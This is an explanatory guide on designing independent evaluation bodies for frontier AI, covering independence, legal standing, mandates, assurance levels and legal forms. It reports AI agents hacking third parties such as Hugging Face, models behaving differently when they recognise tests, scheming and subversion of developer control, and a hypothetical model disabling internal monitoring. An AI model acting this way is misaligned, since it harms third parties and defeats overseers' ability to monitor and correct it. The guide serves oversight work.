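# How to Design Independent Evaluation Bodies for Advanced AI: Legal Standing, Mandate, Funding and Governance

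## What independent evaluation bodies are and who does this work now

An independent evaluation body is a public or private organisation that assesses advanced AI systems, or the companies that develop them, without being under those companies' control. Its staff test what a system can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work. Some bodies also examine how developers make decisions about safety. The systems are general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

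Developers run such tests themselves and publish some of the results when they release a model, usually in a document called a system card. But the people who judge whether the model is safe enough work for a company that gains from releasing it, and outsiders can rarely check the evidence. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), system cards often give few details of how the testers reached their results. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for laws on outside verification, told NPR that the field of independent evaluation consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

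### Evaluation, verification and audit

If a developer claims that its new model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, an outsider could evaluate the model, verify the claim or audit the company.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems and of the organisations that run them. In a biology evaluation, biologists would set the model questions and tasks, such as planning a laboratory procedure or finding the fault in a failed one, and score its answers. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists the feasibility of laboratory planning among the subjects outside teams assessed for GPT-5. A careful evaluator would also ask for a copy of the model without its safeguards, because refusals hide what the model knows and a determined user may get round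 the safeguards.

An evaluation measures how well a model, set up in a particular way, performs particular tasks. It cannot prove that a model is incapable of something, because repeated failures show only that these testers did not get useful help with the prompts they used and the few days they had. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to draw conclusions from results beyond the test settings. Models have also become better at recognising tests, and may behave differently when they do. Mallen still thinks evaluations have produced fairly strong evidence on some points, for instance that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals.

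Verification means confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. "Cannot help" is too vague to verify, so a verifier would first break it into statements that could turn out false, such as that the model scored below a stated threshold on a stated test, that the testers saw the same model customers now use, or that the filter for dangerous biology questions runs on every route to the model. Some of these statements require a new evaluation, while others can be checked from logs and settings. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, proposes this kind of design in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in which the developer states its safety claims and the evaluators try to verify or falsify them.

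An audit of an AI developer examines the company as well as the model. A third party uses non-public information to verify the developer's claims and to judge its systems and practices against a stated standard, such as a law or the developer's own safety policy. To check the weapon claim, auditors would read internal risk assessments and interview staff. They would ask who inside the company can use a version without safeguards, whether a thief could copy the model and remove the filter, and whether managers pressed the safety team to sign off early. A developer could fail the audit even if its model did well on every biology test. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to judge the whole organisation by one part of it.

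They also grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much the auditor takes on trust. The levels range from audits that rely heavily on what the company supplies to audits that could rule out serious deception. They consider the top two levels infeasible for now.

Journalists and politicians use these words loosely. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, for example, describes evaluators as people who audit systems. A body's name for its work is therefore worth checking against what it did. SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses the biological capabilities of models, carried out an evaluation when it tested OpenAI's Astra model for four business days before its public release. SecureBio had reduced the scope of its testing to fit the time.

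### Four kinds of independence

An independent evaluator must at least be free from the developer's control. Even then, it can depend on the developer, or on somebody else, in ways that bias its judgement.

Financial independence means that the evaluator has no stake in the company and no income that depends on pleasing it. Anthropic accepts in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors avoid relying on any one client for a material share of revenue. Other professions often set that limit at 10 or 15 per cent of annual fees, which would be hard to meet in a market with so few developers. Financial ties can also extend beyond evaluation fees. Accenture, a consulting firm whose staff evaluate Anthropic from inside the company,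 also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to other companies.

Who chooses the evaluator matters as much as who pays. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) includes the complaint that safety claims rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. This is a fair description of most private work, but "entirely" is an overstatement because government institutes also test models.

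Organisational independence is the freedom to decide what to examine, who will do it, how long it will take and what the report will state. Evaluators often have less of this freedom than their legal separation from the developer suggests. SecureBio had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate Astra but got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, gives 20 as the minimum an independent evaluation often needs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies hold all the bargaining power. Even an evaluator that takes no money can have a reason to soften its report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to being careful because they want the companies to let them back in.

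METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, has disclosed a tie of this sort. It takes no payment from AI companies, but it works with their unreleased models and does not pay for all the computing power it uses. It acknowledges that this gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with those companies.

Intellectual independence, which means that evaluators form their own view of what could go wrong and how to measure it, is harder to see from outside. A team that shares the developer's assumptions will probably share its blind spots, even if no money is involved. METR has also disclosed that it works in a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, considers some ties of this kind unavoidable, because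 people with the necessary expertise will have met during their careers. Hiring only people with no connection to the industry would avoid these ties but exclude much of the expertise. A body can also be dominated by one school of thought about AI risk, whether alarmed or dismissive, and a register of financial interests would not reveal this.

Political independence means that no government, party or office-holder can steer the findings. A state institute may be better able than a small charity to resist pressure from a company, but ministers can usually redirect it. A government can also come to share the industry's interests. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported in June 2026 that senior US officials had discussed acquiring government stakes in major AI companies. If they had gone ahead, federal evaluators would have been testing the products of companies their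 own government partly owned.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that private auditors should do most of the auditing while public authorities set the rules and punish negligence. That would spread power over AI oversight among several institutions. Some of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that could sell or perform such audits, which is a reason to scrutinise the proposal but does not refute it.

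### Legal standing and mandate

A body's legal standing is whether it exists as a legal person and what rights, powers and protections the law gives it. (American lawyers also use "standing" more narrowly, for the right to bring a case before a court.) A legal person, such as a company or a registered charity, can own property, employ people, sign contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. An informal group of researchers generally cannot, so its members must sign contracts and bear the risk personally.

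Registration is usually simple, but it gives an evaluation body no power over anyone else. The right to demand a developer's documents or enter its offices without its consent has to come from law. Protections for evaluators are separate from both. Brundage and colleagues ask for "safe harbors", rules that shield auditors and researchers who act in good faith, provided the auditors follow established practice.

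A body's mandate consists of the tasks it may perform, the source of its authority to perform them, and the limits on that authority. A body with sound legal standing may still have only the mandate it wrote for itself.

A charter that the body writes for itself is the weakest kind of mandate, because it states the body's purpose for staff and donors but obliges no developer to cooperate. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, for example, METR describes its first work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots, and argues that evaluators need formal arrangements and commitments on access. The same post quotes an earlier assessment of OpenAI's GPT-4 by ARC, the organisation from which METR grew. To judge the risks reliably, ARC would still have had to test the final version and train the model further itself, but its charter gave it no way to insist on either.

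A contract also binds the developer, but only within its terms and until it expires. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement under which six Apollo staff are to work within OpenAI for four months, with access limited to an agreed scope and a right to explain those limits publicly. Apollo can hold OpenAI to this agreement but cannot require OpenAI to extend it.

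In public designation, a public authority formally decides that an organisation is qualified to carry out a defined kind of evaluation. Recent American bills and laws use the term independent verification organization, or IVO, for a private evaluator that an authority has licensed or designated. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws in 2026 that prepare for designation. One sets standards for IVOs and the other creates a registry of evaluators. Designation makes an evaluator easier to trust, but it doesn't bring in work unless something else leads developers to hire designated evaluators.

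A statute can supply that. Illinois legislators passed a bill in 2026, SB 315, under which auditors check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, went further. According to Transformer, under the June draft the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license IVOs, developers would have to retain one, and the auditors would also judge whether the safety measures were adequate. However, a statute applies only within its jurisdiction, and a higher legislature may displace it. The same federal draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

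An international resolution, such as one from the United Nations General Assembly, comes last because it can represent the most states. General Assembly resolutions on subjects like this are recommendations. The Security Council can adopt binding resolutions, but the United States and China, home to most leading developers, can each veto them. According to the Finnish foreign ministry, nearly 30 countries have already given looser backing by supporting a joint statement that calls for independent AI evaluations. A statute in one large market may well have more influence than this kind of international backing on whether a developer gives evaluators access.

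A treaty, by contrast, binds the states that join it under international law. Without one, no state has to admit foreign evaluators to its territory, no international body can overrule a government that refuses, and an evaluator's staff have no immunity from local courts unless the host country grants it. The remaining tools are national laws, which can reach foreign developers that sell in the country, along with contracts, purchasing rules, insurers' conditions and agreements between governments to accept the same evaluator's work.

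David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, thinks mid-sized countries and California could pool their economic weight to get the largest companies to cooperate. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, expects any international framework to be very hard to build before the United States has a domestic one. A treaty also faces a technical obstacle, because nobody can yet carry out an audit at the highest of the four assurance levels, which The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* describes as "treaty-grade".

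### The field in late 2026

Demand for outside evaluators rose in 2026 because AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, attacked real computers while their developers were testing them. Taylor's *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) cites disclosures that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked third parties this way. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, and six companies pledged in a White House accord to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Anthropic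 and OpenAI had named their first teams by mid-November, but researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) considered OpenAI's program much narrower than what it had promised.

The main bodies now at work are these:

- METR assesses what AI agents can do and reviews developers' own risk assessments. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six of its staff have office space and equipment at Anthropic.
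- Apollo Research looks for models that try to subvert their developers' control.
- SecureBio tests biological capabilities, and Transluce, another non-profit, is to look for gaps in OpenAI's own evaluations.
- Commercial firms include Accenture and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish findings too.
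- Government institutes, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI in the United States, have tested models before release, on legal footings that differ from country to country.
- New York State has opened a testing programme at Binghamton University. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that it can study only what companies disclose publicly.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The Act lets the Commission evaluate such models itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

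Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) as an American non-profit in 2025, and it launched publicly in January 2026. Its purpose, Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI*, is to make third-party auditing of the most advanced AI "effective and universal". AVERI plans a few pilot audits but does not mean to become a regular auditor. It works on the detailed standards and tools that auditors need, and on giving companies reasons to submit to an audit.

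AVERI staff helped write AEF-1, the first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a "gold" one that would settle, for instance, when developers should let auditors see how they train a model. AVERI also has potential conflicts of interest. Its donors include Fathom, the AI Underwriting Company and some current and former employees of AI developers, though no donor supplies a majority of its money. Several developers have also offered it free use of their models.

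## Defining what the body evaluates, for whom, and what its findings trigger

A written mandate must specify what the body examines, which risks it looks for, who uses its findings and what happens after a bad finding. These choices affect one another. A body whose findings can stop a release needs stronger evidence than one that only gives advice, so its staff need more time and more access to the developer.

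### The object of the evaluation

The narrowest option is to evaluate a single model. Evaluators can specify it exactly and repeat their tests, and a small team may finish in days or weeks. But the result applies only to the version they tested. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that each updated version needs a fresh review, and that evaluators should not attach a finding to a whole model family or brand. Some relevant changes happen outside the developer. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, treats new agent frameworks (software that lets a model carry out long tasks) and newly discovered ways around safeguards as reasons to test. A mandate that allows retesting only when the developer updates its model would miss these changes.

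A deployed system is the model plus the instructions, data, tools and people around it. An employer might use one model both to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and Kalkar and colleagues think that only the screening might need an independent evaluation. Laboratory results may not carry over to either use. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, cite a randomised trial in which METR found that people unexpectedly took longer over software tasks when they used AI agent tools. The tools have changed since, but a test of the agents alone would not have revealed the effect.

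Evaluating a deployed system usually requires records from both the developer, which knows how it trained the model, and the customer, which has any logs and complaints it kept. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment insurance agency relied on an outside software company for data about its own automated system and failed to give the state auditor complete or timely records.

Company practice includes security, internal use of models and how managers decide that a model is safe enough. Apollo Research argues that some of the worst risks arise in these areas. A model that works against its developer could do damage long before its release, for instance by tampering with its successor. The risk also depends on procedures, such as whether the company monitors every internal use and how staff respond to an alert. Evaluators who receive only the finished model cannot examine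 any of these practices.

Evaluators investigating an incident can reconstruct which safeguard failed and whether anyone ignored a warning, provided the company kept its logs. A mandate for this work should therefore include a duty to preserve records. The volume of those records can also be a problem. Chen and colleagues note that investigators of the Hugging Face attack used other AI agents to search for harmful actions, and acknowledged that this method had its own limitations and biases.

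### AI Assurance Levels

Two evaluators can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence, one using a company's summary of its own tests and the other using the company's logs. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that would let readers tell such audits apart. A level describes how much confidence an audit supports and is not a safety grade, so a company could do badly in an audit at any level.

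AAL-1 matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. If the company claims that a filter blocks dangerous biology questions, the auditors might test the filter on the version they receive and read the company's account of where it runs. Their conclusion holds only if the version is genuine and the account is accurate. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a starting point for all frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art.

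At AAL-2 the auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole organisation. To check the filter, they might compare the company's account of it with the logs, ask engineers who is able to switch it off, and find out whether staff use an unfiltered version internally. AAL-2 is the paper's near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art.

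At AAL-3, auditors would take still less for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. At AAL-4, they could rule out any deception large enough to matter, such as the company hiding an unfiltered copy of the model on undisclosed computers. Since neither level is feasible yet, Brundage and colleagues propose early pilots with the leading companies and research into the missing techniques.

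Low assurance weakens a reassuring finding much more than a warning. If auditors at AAL-1 get the model to give detailed help with a weapon, that finding stands even if they saw little else. If they get no such help, it may be because the company gave them the wrong model or too little time. A mandate should therefore require a higher assurance level for reassuring findings than for warnings.

Even a sound conclusion can go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to state its assumptions and to lapse when one of them stops being true. They would review slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, add further reviews after a major release or serious incident, and monitor fast-changing parts of the system automatically.

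### Testing the developer's own claims

Evaluators can also start from the developer's safety claims and try to disprove them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers set up, describes a related job, the robustness assessment, in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). In this assessment, outsiders examine a safety claim using different methods from the developer's.

Apollo Research has designed its version around scheming, which means that a model covertly works against its developer in pursuit of goals nobody intended. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), "subversion" means an attempt by a model to undermine the mechanisms that align or control it or its successors. To continue safely, a developer should be able to make these claims with confidence:

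1. Training gave the model no incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the company used it internally.
4. The company would detect the reasoning behind any attempt.

Each claim requires different evidence. Evaluators need training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training, to check the first. They can check the second by running their own tests, but they need logs and alerts to check the third. They could check the fourth by planting examples of subversive reasoning and counting how many the monitoring catches. A single logged attempt would disprove the third claim, but a clean log is weak evidence for it until evaluators have tested the fourth and found that the monitoring works.

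Apollo Research is now trying the method in its four-month pilot at OpenAI. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's wording of the claims, which differs slightly from Apollo's. In OpenAI's wording, the second claim is that strong evaluations "do not elicit subversion". Evaluators can check that directly, because it concerns test results. Apollo's version is a conclusion about the model's tendencies, which is closer to what a reader wants to know but much harder to establish.

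This design leaves a developer less room for vague assurances, and the developer cannot complain that evaluators applied a standard it never accepted. Its main weakness is that the developer writes the claims, so a company with poor security could make no claim about security. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and to adjust the scope when they find something unexpected. A mandate could similarly let evaluators add claims to the developer's list.

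Evaluators also need to be able to report that there is too little evidence to find a claim true or false. According to thezvi, the pilot's terms bar Apollo from publishing what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that and explain how it limits the conclusions. Kalkar and colleagues would treat "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding in such cases, so that a company cannot pass by withholding records.

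### Catastrophic risk or everyday harm

The main American proposals for mandatory evaluation focus on catastrophic risks at the largest developers. Kalkar and colleagues put three measures in this group: the Illinois law SB 315, the federal draft, and the FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026.

The case for this focus is that the harm could be enormous and irreversible, and that few companies could cause it. A few dozen evaluation organisations cannot examine every product that contains AI, but they could examine a handful of developers thoroughly. Existing regulators also cover many everyday harms, in areas such as lending, medicine and employment. Some of the evidence that Kalkar and colleagues cite supports this focus too. In a survey conducted as part of a study for a Virginia legislative commission, respondents found independent verification useful mainly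 where harm would be severe or hard to reverse, or where existing oversight was insufficient.

Kalkar and colleagues object that this agenda suits developers and neglects harms that are already common. In another survey they cite, 91 per cent of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. Those organisations need to know whether a tool is reliable, secure and accessible in their own setting, which they cannot learn from a test of whether the model can help build a weapon. Miriam Vogel, head of the non-profit EqualAI, similarly says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that most people encounter AI through banks, social media platforms, news organisations and other companies that use it.

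Kalkar and colleagues fear that evaluators who train their staff and develop their methods only for developers' questions will be poorly equipped to answer anyone else's. As an example of evaluation that serves other people, they describe an AI tutor built on a leading model. The evaluators would need competence in education as well as AI, and their findings would help schools, teachers and parents decide whether to use the tutor. Two of them run a programme that develops evaluation methods for AI in real-world use, so they have a stake in the outcome.

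The practical objection to a broad mandate is harder to answer. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that moving from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds sources of variance to the final result. Evaluation is also expensive. Chen and colleagues report that evaluating several agents on one benchmark, ExploitBench, cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits. Kalkar and colleagues' own rule that a finding should not transfer automatically from one setting to another would add to the cost. If a hundred school districts used the tutor in different ways, a strict reading of the rule could require a hundred evaluations.

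They answer that lawmakers should decide which uses need an independent evaluation. The criteria would include the severity and reversibility of the harm, the number and vulnerability of the people affected, and whether those people can contest a decision. For many uses, the developer's own tests or existing rules would be enough. This makes the proposal more workable but brings it closer to the other side's position, because much of what gets evaluated now depends on the severity of the harm.

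The dispute conflates two questions: whose systems to examine, and how serious a harm must be to be covered. Brundage and colleagues answer them separately. They would audit only frontier developers, but for a wide range of risks, including deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm. Conversely, a water company that lets an AI agent control its pumps could create a severe risk without developing any model.

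A new body with a small staff should probably start with the leading developers, because they hold the evidence that is hardest for anyone else to get. The mandate should list the harms it leaves out, so that nobody mistakes silence about them for approval. It can still help with everyday harms if it requires developers to share information with whoever evaluates products built on their models, which Kalkar and colleagues also recommend.

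### Who the findings are for

Different readers need different things from the same evaluation. The developer needs technical detail early enough to fix a fault. Patricia Paskov of AVERI described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixing and more testing before a company decides on release. A regulator needs to know whether the company broke a particular rule, with evidence that would survive a challenge in court. A hospital choosing a diagnostic tool needs to know how it performs on patients like its own. The public needs a short account that includes what the evaluators could not test.

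Kalkar and colleagues warn against confusing the company under evaluation with the people whose decisions the findings should support. A body can serve several clients, but its mandate should name the one that comes first. Suppose evaluators find a flaw in a model a week before its release, and an older model already in use has the same flaw. The developer wants to fix it quietly. The regulator wants to know at once, and existing customers would want a warning, although a warning could also alert attackers. Without instructions, staff will probably do what the client they see every day wants, and that client is usually the developer.

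### What a finding triggers

Apollo Research says embedded evaluations could be worthless if, among other things, their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. A mandate, or the law and contracts around it, can attach several kinds of consequences to a finding.

| Consequence | Who acts | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The developer | Early access and the trust of its staff | The developer ignores the advice and nobody outside finds out |
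| Public statement | Customers, journalists, legislators | The right to publish | Readers take a narrow finding for general approval |
| Condition of release | The developer, before launch | A law or contract, and enough time to test | The evaluation becomes a formality, and internal use escapes it |
| Power to block | A public authority | A statute, a threshold and a right of appeal | Officials give way to pressure, or the threshold is too high to use |
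| Market demand | Insurers, investors, public buyers | Reports they can compare across companies | Companies look for a lenient evaluator |

Evaluators can guard against misreading by reporting their findings in a fixed format. Kalkar and colleagues propose a public statement for every evaluation, with required sections on what the evaluation covered, its overall result and its limitations.

Evaluation can be a weak or a strong condition of release. A weak condition requires the developer to complete an evaluation before launch, whatever the result. A strong condition also requires a favourable finding, which lets the evaluator block the release. Neither addresses a dangerous model that staff are already using inside the company.

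#### Blocking a release

Kalkar and colleagues call evaluators' findings "evidence, not verdicts" and would leave regulators, courts, insurers and buyers to decide how to act on them. This protects evaluators from some of the pressure that comes with a veto, and it makes sense while the science of evaluation is still weak.

Anthropic, OpenAI and the sponsors of the Great American AI Act, a federal draft, propose different responses to a bad finding. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a draft bill that Anthropic has offered to Congress would have the government act only if an evaluation finds an imminent catastrophic risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. The event would have to be able to kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The Great American AI Act provides for audits twice a year by licensed evaluators, but Kalkar and colleagues do not list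 a power to stop a release among its main provisions.

OpenAI has so far acted through contracts. The terms thezvi quotes from OpenAI's agreement with Apollo concern access and publication, so a bad finding could have an effect only through publicity or the company's own decisions.

Anthropic's threshold would give a government a definite reason to act, but evaluators would find "imminent" hard to judge because they can measure whether a model helps with a weapon but can rarely tell how soon somebody will use it. A rule that takes effect only when evaluators find danger also favours a company that gives them too little evidence to find it.

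A regulator could reverse the burden of proof and require the developer to show that the model is safe enough, so that missing evidence would count against release. This rule would deal better with concealment, but it would also hold back some safe models, and the law would have to define how much evidence is enough. A temporary hold is a compromise between the two rules, in which a bad or incomplete finding pauses the release for a fixed period while a public authority decides.

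#### Demand from insurers, investors and public buyers

Insurers, investors and buyers can give a developer reason to undergo evaluation without any power to block deployment. Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. A company that knows its general policy excludes AI has a reason to buy separate cover, and the new insurer can ask for an audit before setting a price. Governments could increase this demand by requiring their AI suppliers to hold explicit AI cover. Two of the paper's co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in such a market.

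Insurance works less well for catastrophes, which are too rare to price and too large for insurers to pay. A developer that could never pay for the damage also has little financial reason to insure against all of it. Investors may demand an audit to avoid a scandal or a lawsuit, but they also profit if the company releases its model before a competitor does.

Public buyers can often act sooner, by writing an audit requirement into their next contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend this, with especially strong requirements for systems in health and defence. Such requirements reach only companies that want government contracts. Connecticut's pilot programme offers another incentive, since a company that passes verification can obtain supporting evidence for use in civil cases. If the evaluator was lenient, that evidence could weaken a claim brought by someone the system has harmed.

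### Functions to keep apart

A body that tests models may be tempted to also write the standards, license other evaluators and punish companies that fail. Each of these functions can distort its judgement. If it writes the standard, it will tend to include what it already knows how to test. If it competes with the evaluators it licenses, it decides whether its rivals can operate. If it can impose fines, the developer's staff may want a lawyer before answering questions. A body that sells advice on fixing faults will later have to judge its own advice. Kalkar and colleagues would stop evaluators from selling such services to the companies they evaluate, much as American law bars financial auditors from certain consulting work.

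Their scheme gives each function to a different institution. Lawmakers decide which uses need evaluation, and standards bodies define the requirements. A designation body approves evaluators and checks their work but runs no evaluations. An arbitration authority settles disputes over access, while a panel of other evaluators reviews contested findings. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would have final approval of the non-profit's standards. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies.

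A drawback is that this requires a large number of institutions. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of them do not exist yet, and a field of a few dozen organisations would struggle to staff them all. Some overlap is probably unavoidable at first, and not all of it is harmful. People who run tests learn where the tests break down, so it makes sense for them to do research on methods too.

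Combining testing with licensing is worse, and the American proposals come close to doing so. The federal draft would have CAISI, which already tests models, also license the private evaluators. The FRONTIER AI Act would instead have the Commerce Department, to which CAISI belongs, issue the licences while CAISI develops frameworks and standards. If lawmakers accept an overlap like this to get started, they should set an end date for it.

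### A sample mandate clause

Founders might be tempted by a clause like this one, which few people would oppose:

> The Institute promotes AI safety by evaluating leading models for significant risks and sharing its findings with relevant stakeholders, who take appropriate action.

Suppose the body's evaluators discover that an unreleased model has been disabling the monitoring on a developer's internal network. The company replies that the model is a research prototype and so not a "leading model". It adds that the risk is not "significant", because no customer can use the model, and that its own safety team is the only "relevant stakeholder". The safety team records the problem, which the company considers "appropriate action", and the model keeps running without anyone having broken the clause.

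A stricter version could read:

> The Institute evaluates the general-purpose AI models listed in Annex A, including versions that the developer uses only internally. It also examines the developer's safeguards, monitoring and release decisions for those models, and any incident in which one of them enters a computer system without permission. It checks whether the models help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and whether they try to escape or weaken their developer's control. Each report lists the main harms that the Institute did not examine. The developer states its safety claims in writing before each evaluation, and the Institute may add others. The Institute finds each claim supported, contradicted or undetermined, and states the assurance level, which must be AAL-2 or above for a claim to be found supported. It sends its findings to the Regulator first and to the developer on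 the same day, and publishes a summary within 30 days. If the Institute finds a claim contradicted, or undetermined because the developer withheld evidence, the developer suspends internal use of the model and does not release it until the Regulator decides. The Regulator decides within 20 working days, and the developer may appeal to a court. A finding lapses when the developer makes a change listed in Annex B, or when anyone discovers a new way round the safeguards. The Institute does not write the standards it applies, license evaluators, impose penalties or sell advice to developers.

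In the same case, the first paragraph now covers the prototype, as long as Annex A defines models broadly enough to include it, and the second covers the behaviour. If the company never claimed that its monitoring was secure, the Institute can add that claim and find it contradicted. The Regulator learns of the finding on the same day as the company, and internal use stops while the Regulator decides.

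A charity could adopt the second, sixth and seventh paragraphs on its own. The duties on the developer need a contract or a statute, and only a statute can oblige the Regulator to decide. The deadline is a weak point because an understaffed regulator will sometimes miss it. As drafted, the hold then continues at the developer's expense, which gives the developer a reason to lobby for a better-staffed regulator. If the hold ended automatically after 20 days, a developer with a dangerous model could wait for it to expire.

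## Choosing a legal form

An evaluation body's legal form largely determines who can close it, redirect its work, cut its budget or overrule its findings. It also affects whether staff can see classified information, which some tests of weapons and hacking capabilities require. Founders have five main options: a non-profit, a commercial firm, a unit inside a government department, an agency with its own statute, or an industry-funded regulator that a public authority supervises.

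### Legal personality in practice

Suppose four researchers without an organisation want to test an unreleased model, and the developer asks them to sign a confidentiality agreement. If confidential information leaked, any of them could lose their savings. Any grant would go into one person's private bank account. If one researcher left, the others might lose the right to use the test questions that person wrote.

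If the researchers register a charity or a company, the agreement, the grant and the questions belong to the organisation and stay with it when people leave. Creditors can normally claim only what the organisation owns. It can sue a developer that withholds promised access. The developer can also sue it, for instance over a leak or a false statement in a report, so it should have insurance before it publishes.

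A new team can also start inside an existing organisation and use its legal personality, as METR did at ARC until 2023. The host signs the contracts and holds the money, but it can end the project.

Government units tend never to become separate legal persons. AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office have their own names and directors, but legally they are part of the state or, for the AI Office, the European Union. A draft report from such a unit legally belongs to the minister's own department, so a minister who dislikes it does not have to overrule another organisation, and the unit cannot go to court to object.

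### Non-profits

METR has no shareholders, so no developer can buy it. Its board can change its priorities within its charitable purpose. The board can also close it, but any remaining money then has to go to another charitable or public purpose. American officials can step in if a charity misuses its funds, but they have no general power to rewrite its findings. Founders who want an international role sometimes register a Swiss foundation or association instead.

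Donors can still stop paying, and developers can stop giving access. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) observes that, at most AI companies, outsiders can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. It suggests that a contract could later give an outsider the authority to stop a release, and that legislation could then make the arrangement permanent. A non-profit could hold that authority without becoming part of the government, but the developer would first have to agree to the contract.

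Classified information is harder for a private body to get. In the United States, an organisation generally needs a government sponsor before it can obtain clearance to handle secrets, so officials have to want its help. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues) describes large-scale work with classified material as difficult in the private sector and, for the most sensitive material in some fields, impossible. It also warns against exaggerating the need for clearances. An evaluator can test whether a model helps a novice fix a failed laboratory procedure without seeing any secrets. RAND, an American non-profit research institute, has worked with classified material for decades, so being a non-profit does not in itself rule out access.

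### Commercial firms

A firm can raise money from investors and pay salaries closer to what developers offer. But its shareholders can sell it, and a developer could buy the firm that tests its models, along with the test questions and whatever the staff know about rival models. A change-of-control clause can guard against this by letting a client end its contract and recover its data if the firm gets a new owner. A regulator could also make a firm's designation lapse if the firm is sold.

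Some founders choose a public benefit corporation, an American type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. This form protects the purpose only partly, because shareholders still elect the directors and members of the public generally cannot sue to enforce it.

Clients cannot formally overrule a firm's findings unless the contract lets them, but they can take their next contract elsewhere. Large consultancies often have staff with security clearances already because they work for governments. A start-up with foreign investors would find it harder to get clearance, since American officials look closely at foreign ownership.

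### Units inside a government department

A government can set up a unit without waiting for legislation and give its staff security clearances and intelligence briefings, but it can rename the unit, replace its head or stop its publications just as quickly. Neither the British nor the American institute has its own statute, so their recent history can help show how much that matters.

#### The renamings of 2025

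The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. At the same time, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and added a team on the criminal misuse of AI. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that officials said the new name reflected a shift towards innovation and standards. Neither change required a legislative vote.

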